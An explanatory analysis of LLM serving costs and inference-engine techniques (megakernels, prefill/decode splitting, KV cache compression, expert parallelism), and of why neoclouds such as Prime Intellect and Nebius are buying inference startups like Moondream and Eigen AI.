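At the $6.25 an hour that Moondream assumed for a B200, Photon's output costs $2.10 per million tokens with two requests running at once and about $0.79 with eight. vLLM's output costs $2.59 and $0.87. Switching from vLLM to Photon therefore saves less than 50 cents per million tokens at either load, while going from two requests to eight on Photon saves about $1.30. Serving more requests at once thus reduces the cost more than changing engines does.

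The hourly price matters even more. SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B200* assumes a neocloud price of $2.07 an hour. At that price, Photon's output would cost about $0.70 per million tokens with two requests and $0.26 with eight.

Moondream compared its $2.10 with prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts. These were the listings for Qwen3.5-27B on 29 September, from the fastest host to the slowest:

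| Host | Median tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 22 | $2.60 | $0.26 |
| Alibaba | 21 | $1.56 | $0.195 |
| AtlasCloud | 13 | $2.16 | $0.27 |
| NovitaAI | 12 | $2.40 | $0.30 |
| Phala | 10 | $2.40 | $0.30 |
| SiliconFlow | 9 | $2.00 | $0.25 |

The $2.10 is only the rent for a GPU that is never idle, while a host's price also has to cover staff, periods of low demand and profit. A direct comparison of the two, which gives Photon 19 to 46 times the speed for about the same money, does not account for those extra costs.

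The workloads differ too. Hosts charge separately for input, which can far exceed output. On one day recorded in OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026), the model processed 842 million prompt tokens and generated about 102 million, including its reasoning. At that ratio and Alibaba's full prices, a host would take in $3.17 per million output tokens, including $1.61 for the accompanying input. Moondream's calculation includes the time its GPU spent on input, but that time was short because its three prompts were short.

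The speeds are even less comparable, because Moondream had a B200 to itself and sent it one or two short requests. The hosts' speeds come from real traffic, with longer prompts and many customers sharing each GPU, and the hosts may use older chips or no drafting. Little of the gap is due to Photon. In Moondream's own tests, vLLM on the same machine gave each of two users about 335 tokens a second, already 15 to 37 times as fast as the hosts.

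Hosts also have a good reason to accept low speeds. In SemiAnalysis's figures for Qwen3.5 on a B200, raising each user's speed from 50 to 200 tokens a second cuts the GPU's total output from 12,503 tokens a second to 4,360 and nearly triples the cost of each token. A host could already sell much faster service with vLLM if it found customers willing to pay for it.

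## Will Photon's methods speed up the large models Prime Intellect serves?

Some of the methods could, but Moondream has yet to show that Photon can run models that large. In Moondream's published tests, the largest model had 27 billion weights, ran on one GPU and handled at most eight requests at once. Prime Intellect's heaviest known traffic goes to GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights and accepts up to a million tokens of text, according to Telnyx (2026), which also hosts it. Even the compressed version that NVIDIA ran on its DGX Stations needs about 464 gigabytes. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the memory available on one B200 GPU at 185 gibibytes, or about 199 gigabytes. The weights alone would therefore need three of these GPUs, and a service with many users spreads them over far more.

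Most published speed tests of these models used earlier versions, but they are still a fair guide. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* describes GLM-5.3 as GLM-5.2 with additional training, which changes the weights but not the amount of work per token. GLM-5.2 keeps the basic structure of earlier GLM-5 models.

### How Prime Inference handles agents

Prime Intellect built its inference service from the platform it used for reinforcement learning. Its *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5 on software tasks with texts of up to 131,000 tokens, using 28 machines with H200 GPUs. That system already ran prefill and decode separately. ByteMaster reports that the same capacity was handling about a trillion tokens a day by the time the company opened Prime Inference to customers on 2 October 2026. If every request were like the agent's turn described earlier, with a prompt of 146,000 tokens and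 a reply of 500, that would be about seven million turns a day, and one token in 293 would be output.

ByteMaster, which its own site labels an AI agent, relays Prime Intellect's measurements of GLM-5.3 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs connected by fast links. No outside test has confirmed these measurements.

A request first goes to a group of GPUs that does only prefill, which builds the KV cache and sends it to a different group that writes the reply. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* explains that the two phases strain different parts of a GPU, so a machine that alternates between them always leaves part of its hardware idle. Prime Intellect reports that one prefill group can support 66 agent sessions, and that the split reduced the 90th-percentile gap between output tokens (the length that nine gaps in ten stay under) by about 40%.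 The average gap may have changed less, since the split mainly prevents occasional long stalls.

The service also stores the KV cache in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. This increased the capacity of one decoder from about seven long agent sessions to eleven. Going from 8 bits to 4 would ideally double the capacity. If 8 bits was the starting point, the smaller gain suggests that part of the cache keeps more precision, or that the scales stored with the 4-bit numbers take up noticeable space. Rounding the keys and values can change what the model pays attention to, so a host has to check the quality of the answers as well as the memory saved. Compressing the cache is not unusual; Cloudflare also does it for its GLM and Kimi models, as its *Smaller, faster, safer* explains.

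If a data centre has problems, Prime Inference automatically moves traffic to another. This protects customers from outages but can require a lot of extra computation for long sessions. A KV cache normally stays on the machines that made it, so unless the company keeps a copy elsewhere, the new data centre has to process the session's whole history again.

ByteMaster also reports that Prime Inference has its own decode kernel. Prime Intellect was therefore already writing this kind of software when it bought Moondream.

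### What a cached prompt is worth

Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* points out that an agent resends its whole session on every turn. In Prime Intellect's typical case, 140,000 tokens are old and 6,000 are new. The table below uses Telnyx's prices for GLM-5.3, which are $1.40 per million new input tokens, $0.26 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Purely for illustration, it assumes the prefill group processes 20,000 tokens a second.

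| One agent turn | With the cache | Without the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens to process | 6,000 | 146,000 |
| Time to process them | 0.3 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Price of the prompt | $0.045 | $0.204 |
| Price of a 500-token reply | $0.002 | $0.002 |

Losing even a small part of the cache can add a lot of prefill work, because the cache can cover nearly all of a prompt. If the engine has to discard 1% of the prompt's tokens from the cache, it must process 1,460 more tokens, which adds 24% to the prefill work. SemiAnalysis calculated that a perfect cache could cover 99.2% of the prompt in the median request of AgentX, its benchmark of coding sessions.

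The mix of cached and new tokens also explains some very high speed figures. vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, counting input and output together. With the proportions in the table, about 440 of those would be output.

All this limits how much a faster decoder can reduce Prime Intellect's costs. In the example, the reply makes up about 5% of the customer's bill. Prices are a poor guide to costs, but an estimate from llm-d, an open-source project for running models across many machines, supports a similar conclusion. For GLM-5.2 running on 64 H200 GPUs at about 40 tokens a second per user, it put GPU rental at $0.05 per million input tokens and $3.55 per million output tokens. At those rates the agent's turn costs about 0.9 cents, a fifth of which goes to the reply. Photon's lead over vLLM on Qwen3.5-27B was 11 to 23%. An engine that decoded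 GLM-5.3 20% faster would cut the cost of the turn by about 3%.

The programmer waiting for the agent would notice more. At 40 tokens a second, the reply takes 12.5 seconds. Decoding 20% faster would save about two seconds per reply, or about three and a half minutes over 100 turns. So Photon's methods offer more to a customer who pays for speed than to a host that wants to serve the same traffic for less money.

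### What a faster program on each GPU leaves unsolved

When a model occupies several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results constantly. Tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, splits each large block of weights so that every GPU computes part of each result. Latent Space's *Megakernels are so dead and so back* quotes a guest on its podcast explaining why merging kernels can't remove this traffic. Attention, for instance, converts a whole row of scores into proportions, which no GPU can do correctly until it knows the other GPUs' contributions to the row.

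llm-d counts two such exchanges per layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. The total is 1.6 milliseconds per pass, which is only 6% of a pass lasting 25 milliseconds but a third of one lasting 5. As a host makes the rest of the model faster, this traffic takes up more of the time.

Tensor parallelism also wastes memory on GLM-5.2. The model compresses each token's keys and values into a single list of numbers that the GPUs can't divide, so a group of eight GPUs keeps eight copies. A 146,000-token session would take up as much memory as 1.17 million tokens stored once. llm-d avoids this with wide expert parallelism. Each GPU handles attention for its own users and keeps their caches, while the experts of the MoE layers are spread over all the GPUs. The GPUs then have to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and send the results back.

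That arrangement works best when the experts are equally busy. Suppose eight GPUs share the experts and a batch of tokens needs 8,000 expert computations. An even split would give each GPU 1,000. If some experts are popular and one GPU gets 1,500, the others must wait for it before the next layer can start. The share of the GPUs' capacity in use is

average load / largest load = 1,000 / 1,500 = 67%

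A megakernel that did every computation 20% faster would shorten the layer, but the share would still be 67%.

Wojdyla's team had this problem when training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. Its kernel gave each GPU a fixed capacity and discarded the excess, 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. A training run can tolerate that loss, but it would change the answers a host gives its customers, so a host needs another remedy, such as keeping copies of popular experts on several GPUs.

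For long prompts, the largest published gains have come from organising prefill differently. One method assigns each group of GPUs a few of the model's layers, then passes the prompt through the groups in chunks. The groups hand over their results once per stage instead of exchanging them in every layer. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, this doubled total output with GLM-5.2 under heavy load and cut the median wait for the first token from 28.6 seconds to 8.7. Each prefill GPU could also hold 3.68 times as much KV cache. Photon's published tests don't address this part of the work.

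Separating prefill from decode creates its own problems. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 service on 24 B300 GPUs that met its prefill target but took nearly 40 milliseconds per output token, or about 25 tokens a second. The engineers found that requests arriving at the decode machines were joining batches already using speculative decoding, and the mixed batches slowed every request in them. Photon's engineers have dealt with similar problems on one GPU, such as finished requests that still have a step running, so this kind of work would suit them well even if the code doesn't carry over.

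### TileRT and the case for one request at a time

The best evidence that a megakernel can speed up a model of this size comes from TileRT, an engine that compiles the whole decode phase into one program. SemiAnalysis tested it on GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, using eight B200 GPUs for decode. These were the speeds for a single user, in tokens per second, compared with the best conventional results in its data:

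| Prompt and reply length | TileRT, 8-bit weights | Conventional engine, 8-bit | Conventional engine, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |

TileRT reduces the delay from traffic between GPUs by handling it inside the program, at the same time as other work. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, had described a similar idea, in which some of a GPU's threads send results to other GPUs while the rest start the next operation. TileRT also gives the GPUs different jobs. For each new token, GLM-5.1 first selects the relevant parts of the history instead of reading all of it. In TileRT, one GPU makes this selection while the other seven do the rest of the attention work.

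Even so, TileRT is well short of the hardware's limit. GLM-5 reads about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits, and eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 1,500 passes a second. At 494 tokens a second, TileRT used at most a third of that bandwidth.

The speed is expensive, because the version tested could handle only one request at a time on each eight-GPU machine. With 8,000-token prompts, a conventional system serving 12 requests gave each user 154 tokens a second, less than half TileRT's speed, but processed 50% more tokens per GPU. SemiAnalysis therefore sees TileRT as a premium option. A host would send most requests to ordinary decode machines and urgent ones to TileRT, with vLLM doing the prefill for both. Z.ai and Xiaomi already sell fast versions of their models this way.

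A fast tier is probably the most natural use for Photon's methods at Prime Intellect, because Photon's published lead is largest when it serves one or two requests at a time, and Prime Inference already has the separate prefill group that a fast tier needs.

Conventional engines can also be fast. A month before SemiAnalysis published its results, LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reported more than 500 tokens a second for one request on eight B300 GPUs, after two weeks of tuning. That is about twice the best conventional speed in SemiAnalysis's table, though it isn't directly comparable with TileRT's result because the SGLang team used newer GPUs and 4-bit weights, which halve the data to read. To reach that speed, the team merged a few neighbouring steps, removed pauses in speculative decoding, and made the selection of relevant history 2.33 times as fast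 with 80,000 tokens of text, none of which required one program for the whole model.

Keeping up with new models is also hard. TileRT supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 when SemiAnalysis wrote about it, and GLM-5.1 was already out of date. A change to the attention mechanism or expert routing invalidates much of the compiled plan. Moondream wrote its compiler to avoid repeating this work, and the many models it added in August and September suggest that it succeeded for small ones. TileRT also has a compiler, but its developers still need a lot of time for each large model. Moondream's compiler would have to handle GLM's selective attention, several GPUs and the traffic between them before Moondream could show that it does any better.

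### Fusing only the expert layers

Engineers can also merge just the part of a model where it helps most. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this for MoE layers. It had already written faster kernels for the computation, but then found that communication between GPUs had become the limiting factor. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* describes a single kernel that sends the tokens to their experts, does the computation and returns the results. Latent Space reports that it was up to 2.37 times as fast as good public alternatives, and raised overall speed by 41%. The two figures would fit together if the MoE layers had taken about half of the total time:

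1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.37) ≈ 1.41

though 2.37 is the best case and the baselines may differ.

Cursor uses the kernel for training on tens of thousands of GPUs. Training processes many tokens in each step, so the result is stronger evidence about prefill than about decode, where each pass handles only a few tokens per user.

For serving, vLLM offers the "mega MoE" kernel from DeepSeek's DeepGEMM library. On eight H200 GPUs, it produced 22 to 44% more output tokens per second than vLLM's default method, according to *GLM 5.3 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running a related Z.ai model. Both this kernel and Cursor's are available to anyone, so Prime Intellect can use them without Moondream.

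Prime Intellect has also written fused expert kernels. It released them on 13 August 2026, two months before it bought Moondream, and there is no sign that Allen or Korrapati worked on them. Prime Intellect's *Prime Flash MoE* (2026) reports that the kernels ran up to 2.4 times as fast as a standard PyTorch method. The company added them to its training software.

Its engineers also found that merging every step into one kernel is sometimes slower. An expert multiplies a token's numbers by one block of weights, transforms the result, and multiplies it by a second block. In the fused version, the intermediate numbers never leave the chip. But each of the GPU's processors holds only a slice of them, so it can compute only a partial answer, and the GPU has to add the partial answers together. For the sizes in the company's example, fusion avoids writing 2 kilobytes of intermediate numbers per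 token and expert, but creates eight partial answers of 4 kilobytes each. The fused version is faster when there are few enough tokens for the partial answers to stay in the GPU's fast cache, but with many tokens they spill into main memory, and three separate kernels are faster. A cost model like the one in Photon's compiler could make this choice automatically, but only if it covers such cases.

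Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used a full megakernel to decode its own MoE model, North Mini Code (Cohere, 2026). When some of the GPU's processors finish their share of the attention work early, the megakernel gives them other work that is ready. The model's design makes this easier because attention and the experts in the same layer can run at the same time. Prime Intellect mostly serves models that other companies designed, so it can't arrange their layers to suit its kernels as Cohere and Moondream can with their own models.

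### Why Together AI deleted its megakernels

The strongest evidence against megakernels comes from Together AI, which helped start the research that made them popular. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) presented a hand-written megakernel for Llama-1B that used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. Together AI built megakernels too, but has since replaced them with Together Compiler, which uses AI agents to rewrite and merge a model's kernels. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports 2,118 tokens a second for Llama 3.2 1B on a B200, compared with 1,649 for its hand-written megakernel.

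That is a 28% gain on a tiny model, where the time per token fell from 0.61 milliseconds to 0.47. Saving 0.14 milliseconds would barely shorten a 25-millisecond pass. A large model has more layers and so more places to save time, but this result is not a reason to expect a 28% gain on GLM-5.3.

It counts mainly against writing megakernels by hand. Together Compiler still merges kernels, and Moondream also gave up hand-tuning because it takes too long. Stuart Sul, who worked on the early megakernels, now leads the Cursor team behind Mixture of Kittens. In *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), he and Chris Ré recall spending a couple of months on race conditions and deadlocks, errors that occur when parts of a program run in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. This year they used AI agents to build a megakernel for an MoE model. They kept the megakernel and deleted the programming framework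 they had made to write the first ones.

This is awkward for Moondream in a different way, since a compiler is also a layer between the engineer and the chip. If agents can write good code directly for each model and GPU, a rival doesn't need Moondream's private compiler to catch up. Together AI is aiming for that, and its *Polymorphic Inference* describes agents that keep adjusting a service as its models, traffic and chips change.

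SemiAnalysis reports that, in TileRT's experience, agents speed up tuning within known patterns, but new kinds of optimisation still depend on expert judgement. Agents can also learn less from a single huge program, because the usual tools measure each kernel separately. If agents continue to need specialists, the founders' knowledge may be worth more to Prime Intellect than the compiler they wrote.

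The podcast guest also objected that engineers can optimise separate kernels one by one and run some of them at the same time, and that companies that experiment with megakernels often don't use them in production. Latent Space added that no serious inference provider was running a huge hand-merged program for a whole model. But Z.ai and Xiaomi use TileRT in production, and in a presentation for the MLSys conference, Together AI listed megakernels in production at Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls. The argument about production use holds up better for hand-written megakernels than for compiled ones.

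Hardware is a more lasting threat to the advantage of megakernels. On Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, a kernel can start part of its work on free processors while the previous kernel finishes on the others. This removes some of the waiting that megakernels were meant to eliminate. Intermediate results would still have to pass through memory between kernels, so the advantage would shrink but probably not vanish.

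### Where Photon already fits

Photon needs the least adaptation for small custom models. A company that trains a model like Ramp's Fast Ask may want its own deployment with only a few requests at a time, which Photon handles best. Fast Ask's 35 billion weights would take about 35 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the model fits on a single GPU. Moondream hasn't published results for that model, but its compiler supports the Qwen family and Moondream 3, which is a mixture of experts.

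Photon's checkpoint-and-replay technique could also be useful in a larger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, though GLM-5.3 itself doesn't need it. According to vLLM's guide, GLM-5.3 Flash includes KDA layers. These are closely related to the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, so wrong guesses are just as hard to undo. Photon's technique should work for them too, at least with few users.

Photon's handling of fixed formats may also help agents. Prime Intellect advertises tool calls that always follow the required structure, so its engine has to rule out invalid tokens at each step. Photon already does this work while the GPU is running when Moondream's models output coordinates. The same overlap should work for tool calls in GLM-5.3, though it would save only a small part of the model's long forward pass.

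Prime Intellect can use Photon as it is for vision and speech. A coding or office agent that operates a computer has to find buttons in screenshots, and it could pass that job to a Moondream model, much as Ramp's agent passes searches to Fast Ask. The large engines still have gaps in vision. vLLM's mega MoE option, for example, works only with text so far and fails on H200s when the input includes pictures or video. In speech, users of voice agents immediately notice a delay of a few tenths of a second, and published tests of Photon already cover both speech recognition and speech generation.

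Live video suits Photon better than it suits Prime Intellect's business. Cameras and robots often need answers faster than a distant data centre can return them, so many customers would run Photon on their own hardware and pay nothing per token. These uses also start from a small base, since Prime Intellect's traffic is mostly text. Thomas and colleagues report that the company's coding agent, Prime Agent, processed more than 8 trillion tokens between its release in August and 9 October. A large picture cut into 12 tiles takes 2,300 tokens, so a vision service would have to process about 3.5 billion such pictures to match that.

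## Why are cloud companies buying inference startups?

Companies that host open-weight models find it hard to stand out, because they can all download the same weights and rent the same NVIDIA chips. Palazzolo calls the market very crowded and presents the Moondream purchase as one neocloud's attempt to differentiate itself. Customers can also switch easily. Sacra's *Prime Intellect enables multi-provider inference* points out that Nebius, a large neocloud, offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's. Many other hosts do too, so a customer moving between two of them may need to change only a web address, an access key and the model's name.

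Hosts therefore compete on price, speed and reliability. In September, six of them sold Qwen3.5-27B through OpenRouter at $1.56 to $2.60 per million output tokens. They also compete on whether their version of a model answers as well as the original, since rounding its numbers too aggressively can make it worse, and on how soon they can offer new models. On an August 2026 call with investors, Nebius's co-founder Roman Chernin listed five open models that had arrived in the previous four weeks, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, a machine-translated record.

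A neocloud could avoid this contest by renting out GPUs and leaving the software to its customers. Chernin explained why Nebius does more than that in an interview, summarised in Chinese in 张's *“AI云新贵”Nebius CEO*. He said only a few dozen companies in the world want bare machines in bulk, and they bring their own software, so the provider adds little. Thousands of businesses might buy tokens, because they build products and don't want to manage GPUs.

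GPUs were scarce in the summer of 2026. Nebius had sold all its capacity, and its first auction of time on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips brought in 15% more than its previous record price. A host that can't get more GPUs can sell more tokens only by using software that produces more on each one. Such software also helps a host that rents its GPUs absorb higher rents. If the rent rises by 15% and the tokens produced per hour rise by 20%, the rental cost per token falls by about 4%.

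### What 20% more tokens are worth

Suppose a GPU costs a host $4 an hour and produces 5 million tokens in that time, which the host sells at $1 per million. The cost is $0.80 per million, and the margin, the share of the price left after paying for the GPU, is 20%. If new software raises output by 20%, to 6 million tokens, the cost becomes

$4 / 6 = $0.67 per million tokens

That is a sixth lower, and the margin rises to 33%. The profit per hour doubles, from $1 to $2, because the extra million tokens bring in a dollar and cost nothing more to produce. Hosts with thin margins gain the most:

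| Margin before | Margin after | Profit per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3 times as high |
| 20% | 33% | 2 times as high |
| 50% | 58% | 1.4 times as high |

The last column applies only if customers buy the extra tokens. If they don't, the host in the example can give up a sixth of its GPUs and still serve the same customers, which raises its profit by two thirds instead of doubling it.

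The gain also depends on rivals not having the same software. If they all get it and competition pushes the price down by a sixth, to $0.83, the host's margin returns to 20% and its profit to $1 an hour, and its customers get the whole benefit. The host would still need the new software, because with the old software its cost would be $0.80 and its margin only 4%.

A 20% faster decoder would bring a much smaller gain with coding agents, cutting the cost of the agent turn described earlier by about 3% and raising a 20% margin to about 22%. To get the larger gain on this traffic, Allen and Korrapati would have to improve prefill and caching as well as decode.

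### Nebius and Eigen AI

Nebius has bought more inference technology than any other neocloud in this comparison. The Amsterdam company split from Yandex, the Russian internet group, in 2024, and sells access to open models through its Token Factory. On 1 May 2026, Nebius (2026) announced that it would buy Eigen AI, a California startup that makes these models run faster, for about $643 million. Eigen had 20 people, according to Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026).

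The founders' research explains some of the interest. Wei-Chen Wang worked on AWQ, a widely used method for storing weights in 4 bits. AWQ uses the values that pass through the weights to identify the most important ones, then reduces the rounding error in those weights. Ryan Hanrui Wang, the chief executive, worked on ways to skip unimportant parts of the attention calculation. Di Jin helped train Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 after their initial training.

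The price comes to about $32 million per employee, but Nebius also got software and existing customers. It had already tested the software before the deal, when the two companies jointly tuned several open models that ranked among the fastest on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing service. Nebius could get some of Eigen's speed as a partner, but buying the company let it decide what the team worked on next.

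Most of the payment was in shares. Bloomberg reports about $98 million in cash and 3.8 million Nebius shares, which implies that each share was valued at roughly $143. Nebius sold new shares to investors during the second quarter at an average of $224. At that price, the payment would have been worth about $950 million.

Eigen's $643 million price makes sense only if Nebius expects much more than a 20% gain from better software, a much larger token business, or both. To recover that amount in three years, Nebius would have to save $214 million a year. If a 20% gain cuts GPU costs by a sixth, the token service would need to be spending almost $1.3 billion a year on GPUs before the improvement. Nebius expected total revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion in 2026, and much of its business is renting GPUs to customers who run their own software.

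Chernin has claimed larger savings, telling his interviewer that Token Factory, which offers about 60 open models, can cut the cost of inference by up to 70% through speculative decoding, better caching and smaller models trained to imitate large ones. At 70%, $306 million of annual GPU spending would be enough. But that is a best case, and rivals can use all three techniques.

The effect of buying Eigen is hard to separate from the rest of Nebius's growth. Nebius planned to build Eigen's software into Token Factory and have the founders open an engineering and research office in the San Francisco Bay Area. In August, Chernin said Nebius's version of GLM-5.2 had a quality score of 100% and led on performance in outside tests. The finance chief, Dado Alonso, credited part of the second quarter's growth to "recent acquisitions", without saying which ones or how much they contributed. Nebius's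 revenue grew 454% in a year, mainly because the company had more GPUs to rent out and used them more fully.

None of this indicates what Moondream was worth. Eigen specialised in the large language models that Nebius sells most widely, while most of Moondream's published work was on small models. Nebius is also a listed company, so it can pay in shares that have a daily market price.

### Nebius and Clarifai

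The Clarifai deal is more like Prime Intellect's purchase, because Clarifai was also known for computer vision before it moved into inference. Nebius (2026) announced on 12 May that Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, would lead its research team and that some of his engineers would join too. Nebius bought Clarifai's patents on inference and on compute orchestration (deciding which machines run which jobs), and got a permanent licence to the related software. The companies did not disclose the terms.

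Nebius left out Clarifai's older vision models and everything connected with its work for the US government and military. The software licence is also non-exclusive, so Clarifai can license the same technology to others, including Nebius's competitors.

Prime Intellect bought all of Moondream, including the vision models, though it may not have wanted them. Moondream is small and has no known defence business to exclude, so buying the whole company may have been easier. Prime Intellect now has to decide what to do with the models, the hosted service and their users, whereas Nebius left most of those decisions to Clarifai.

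Nebius described the two May deals as complementary, with Eigen improving the models and Clarifai improving the system around them. Clarifai gave a similar reason for joining, arguing that efficient service at scale requires model optimisation, software design and orchestration to work together. A software-only startup is at a disadvantage because it has to persuade someone else to run its software on enough GPUs for the savings to matter.

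### Other deals

On 1 October, Nebius announced a third purchase, Inferize. According to *Nebius acquires Inferize to strengthen Nebius Token Factory's production inference stack* (2026), the startup brought experienced systems engineers and technology that launches large models and adds copies of them more quickly. Shorter launch times save money even if each copy runs no faster, because a host whose models take ten minutes to start has to keep spare GPUs running in case demand jumps. If the models start in seconds, the host can use those GPUs for something else. The Moondream deal followed less than two weeks later.

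Companies in other parts of the industry have also bought inference businesses. ABI Research sees three motives: model makers want control over the machines that serve their models and over the cost of serving them, chip makers want inference on their hardware to be cheaper, and cloud providers want to sell more than bare machines. Prime Intellect trains models and rents out GPUs, so it has the first and third motives.

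Mistral, a French company that makes language models, bought the cloud platform Koyeb for the first of these reasons. Cloudflare bought Replicate, a service that lets developers run open models without managing servers, and used it to extend Workers, its platform for running developers' programs. In 2025, NVIDIA bought Lepton AI, which rented out GPUs and ran models on them. These three buyers got working cloud services, whereas Eigen and Moondream were attractive mainly for their small teams and fast software.

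Red Hat's purchase of Neural Magic at the beginning of 2025 shows that a buyer can benefit from an inference engine without owning it. Neural Magic's engineers were major contributors to vLLM, which is open source, so competitors could keep using their work. But Red Hat gained people who understood the engine and could influence its development. It sells support and products built around such software, and it later helped start the llm-d project. Much of Photon is also open, so Prime Intellect could benefit from Moondream's engineers in the same way.

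### Buying engineers and time

Prime Intellect could already run Photon and its megakernels for free, but it had to buy the private compiler and the help of the people who know how to extend it to a new model.

Nebius argues that such people are scarce. An engineer in this field has to understand how a model represents its numbers, how GPU programs process them and how an engine schedules requests, because a change in one of these can undo a gain in another. Open models are usually released without this kind of tuning, and new designs such as mixtures of experts make the tuning harder. Nebius says that most teams can't do the work themselves. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the solution, but Sul and Ré spent two months tracking down errors in their early megakernels, which supports the claim.

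Prime Intellect could already do this work itself. Before the purchase, it had written its own decode kernel and fused expert kernels. The deal seems to be a way to do more of this work sooner, with two experienced people in charge. Hiring them individually might have been cheaper, but they would have had to leave their company, and Prime Intellect would not have got the compiler.

Time matters because models go out of date quickly. If a new team needs six months to make a model run well, customers may have moved on to the next one by then. A team that already has a compiler can start on each new model as it comes out, if the compiler can handle the model's design. Moondream's compiler has not yet handled a model as large as GLM-5.3.

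### How long the advantage lasts

Investors have doubts about how different these companies are. Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune (2026) that the inference provider Fireworks had a technical advantage because many of its founders had built PyTorch, a standard tool for writing AI models. But he said it was unclear how much of the enthusiasm for the field reflected real technical differences. Fireworks raised $250 million at a $4 billion valuation in October 2025.

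Open-source engines are one reason for doubt. vLLM and SGLang already support DFlash, the drafting method that Photon uses, and any competent team could copy pipelined decoding from Moondream's post about it. Many companies also contribute to vLLM and SGLang rather than each writing the same code themselves.

A temporary lead can still be valuable. If a model stays popular for six months and a host has a 20% advantage in output for the first two, until the open engines catch up, the advantage averages about 7% over the six months. It would be worth more if most customers chose a host in the first weeks and then stayed. But the host has to regain the lead with every new model, so it needs to keep the engineers as well as the code.

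AI agents are another threat, because they can now do some of this work. Together AI's compiler already uses them to rewrite GPU kernels, and Prime Intellect used them to rewrite Prime Agent. According to Thomas and colleagues, the agents first worked out which parts of the old program depended on which, then rewrote them and checked that the new version had the same features. They then repeatedly measured the program's speed on benchmarks and records of real sessions, and changed the code to make it faster. Prime Intellect reports that Prime Agent now runs faster and uses fewer resources than most of its rivals.

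The agents used 200 billion tokens. At Telnyx's input prices for GLM-5.3, these would cost about $52,000 if they all came from the cache and $280,000 if none did, so the bill was probably small compared with the price of a company. But a coding tool is easier to rewrite than a GPU program spread over many chips, and the agents had an existing version to copy. TileRT's developers still need experts for new kinds of optimisation. If that remains true, agents will make the best engineers more productive before replacing them, which may be a reason to hire such engineers now.

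The engineers may also leave, a particular risk at a company as small as Moondream, where one departure could remove half of the people who designed the compiler. Paying the sellers in shares can help, but only if they have to stay to receive the shares or wait before selling them. Nebius has not said whether Eigen's founders face either condition, and the terms for Moondream's founders are not public.

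Buyers have tried to keep founders by giving them senior jobs, as Nebius did for Zeiler and Prime Intellect did for Allen and Korrapati. Clarifai also presented the move as a chance to take its technology to "the biggest stage possible". Working on models that need dozens of GPUs could appeal to Moondream's founders in the same way. If they leave, Prime Intellect will still have the compiler, just as Nebius will still have Clarifai's patents and licence. But a compiler loses value quickly when nobody updates it for new models and chips.

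### Vision, voice and computer use in one place

Other hosts need Prime Intellect's permission to sell general access to Moondream 3.1, an advantage the company would keep even if vLLM became faster. The advantage is small so far, since few people seem to use that version.

Moondream's models also fit the cycle of training, running and improving that Prime Intellect sells to its customers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can train either all of a model's weights or just an adapter, and Prime Intellect says it has optimised its machines for running adapters. Prime Intellect had already helped NVIDIA train a vision-language model for business workflows. With Moondream, it owns a small vision-language model and employs the people who designed it.

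A technician at a company that repairs lifts might describe a fault by phone and send a photograph of the control panel. One of Moondream's speech models could transcribe the call, and its vision model could find the damaged part in the photograph. A larger model such as GLM-5.3 could then choose the replacement. If the supplier's ordering system has no API, the vision model could locate the buttons on its web page so that an agent can place the order. When these models pick the wrong part or the wrong button, the company could use the mistakes to train the model responsible.

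The company could already build this with several suppliers. With one supplier, it would have one contract and one set of records, and would send less data between data centres. Because small models are cheap to train, Prime Intellect would probably earn more from running them than from training them.

Businesses may take a while to reach that point. Chernin gave the example of Revolut, a financial technology company that at first spent 99% of its inference budget on closed models such as OpenAI's. As its use grew, the cost became hard to justify and it began to move to open models, but first it had to build tests to tell whether a cheaper model was good enough. Prime Intellect already sells tools for such tests. For vision and speech, a customer would also need labelled pictures and recordings from its own work, and collecting them can take longer than training the model.
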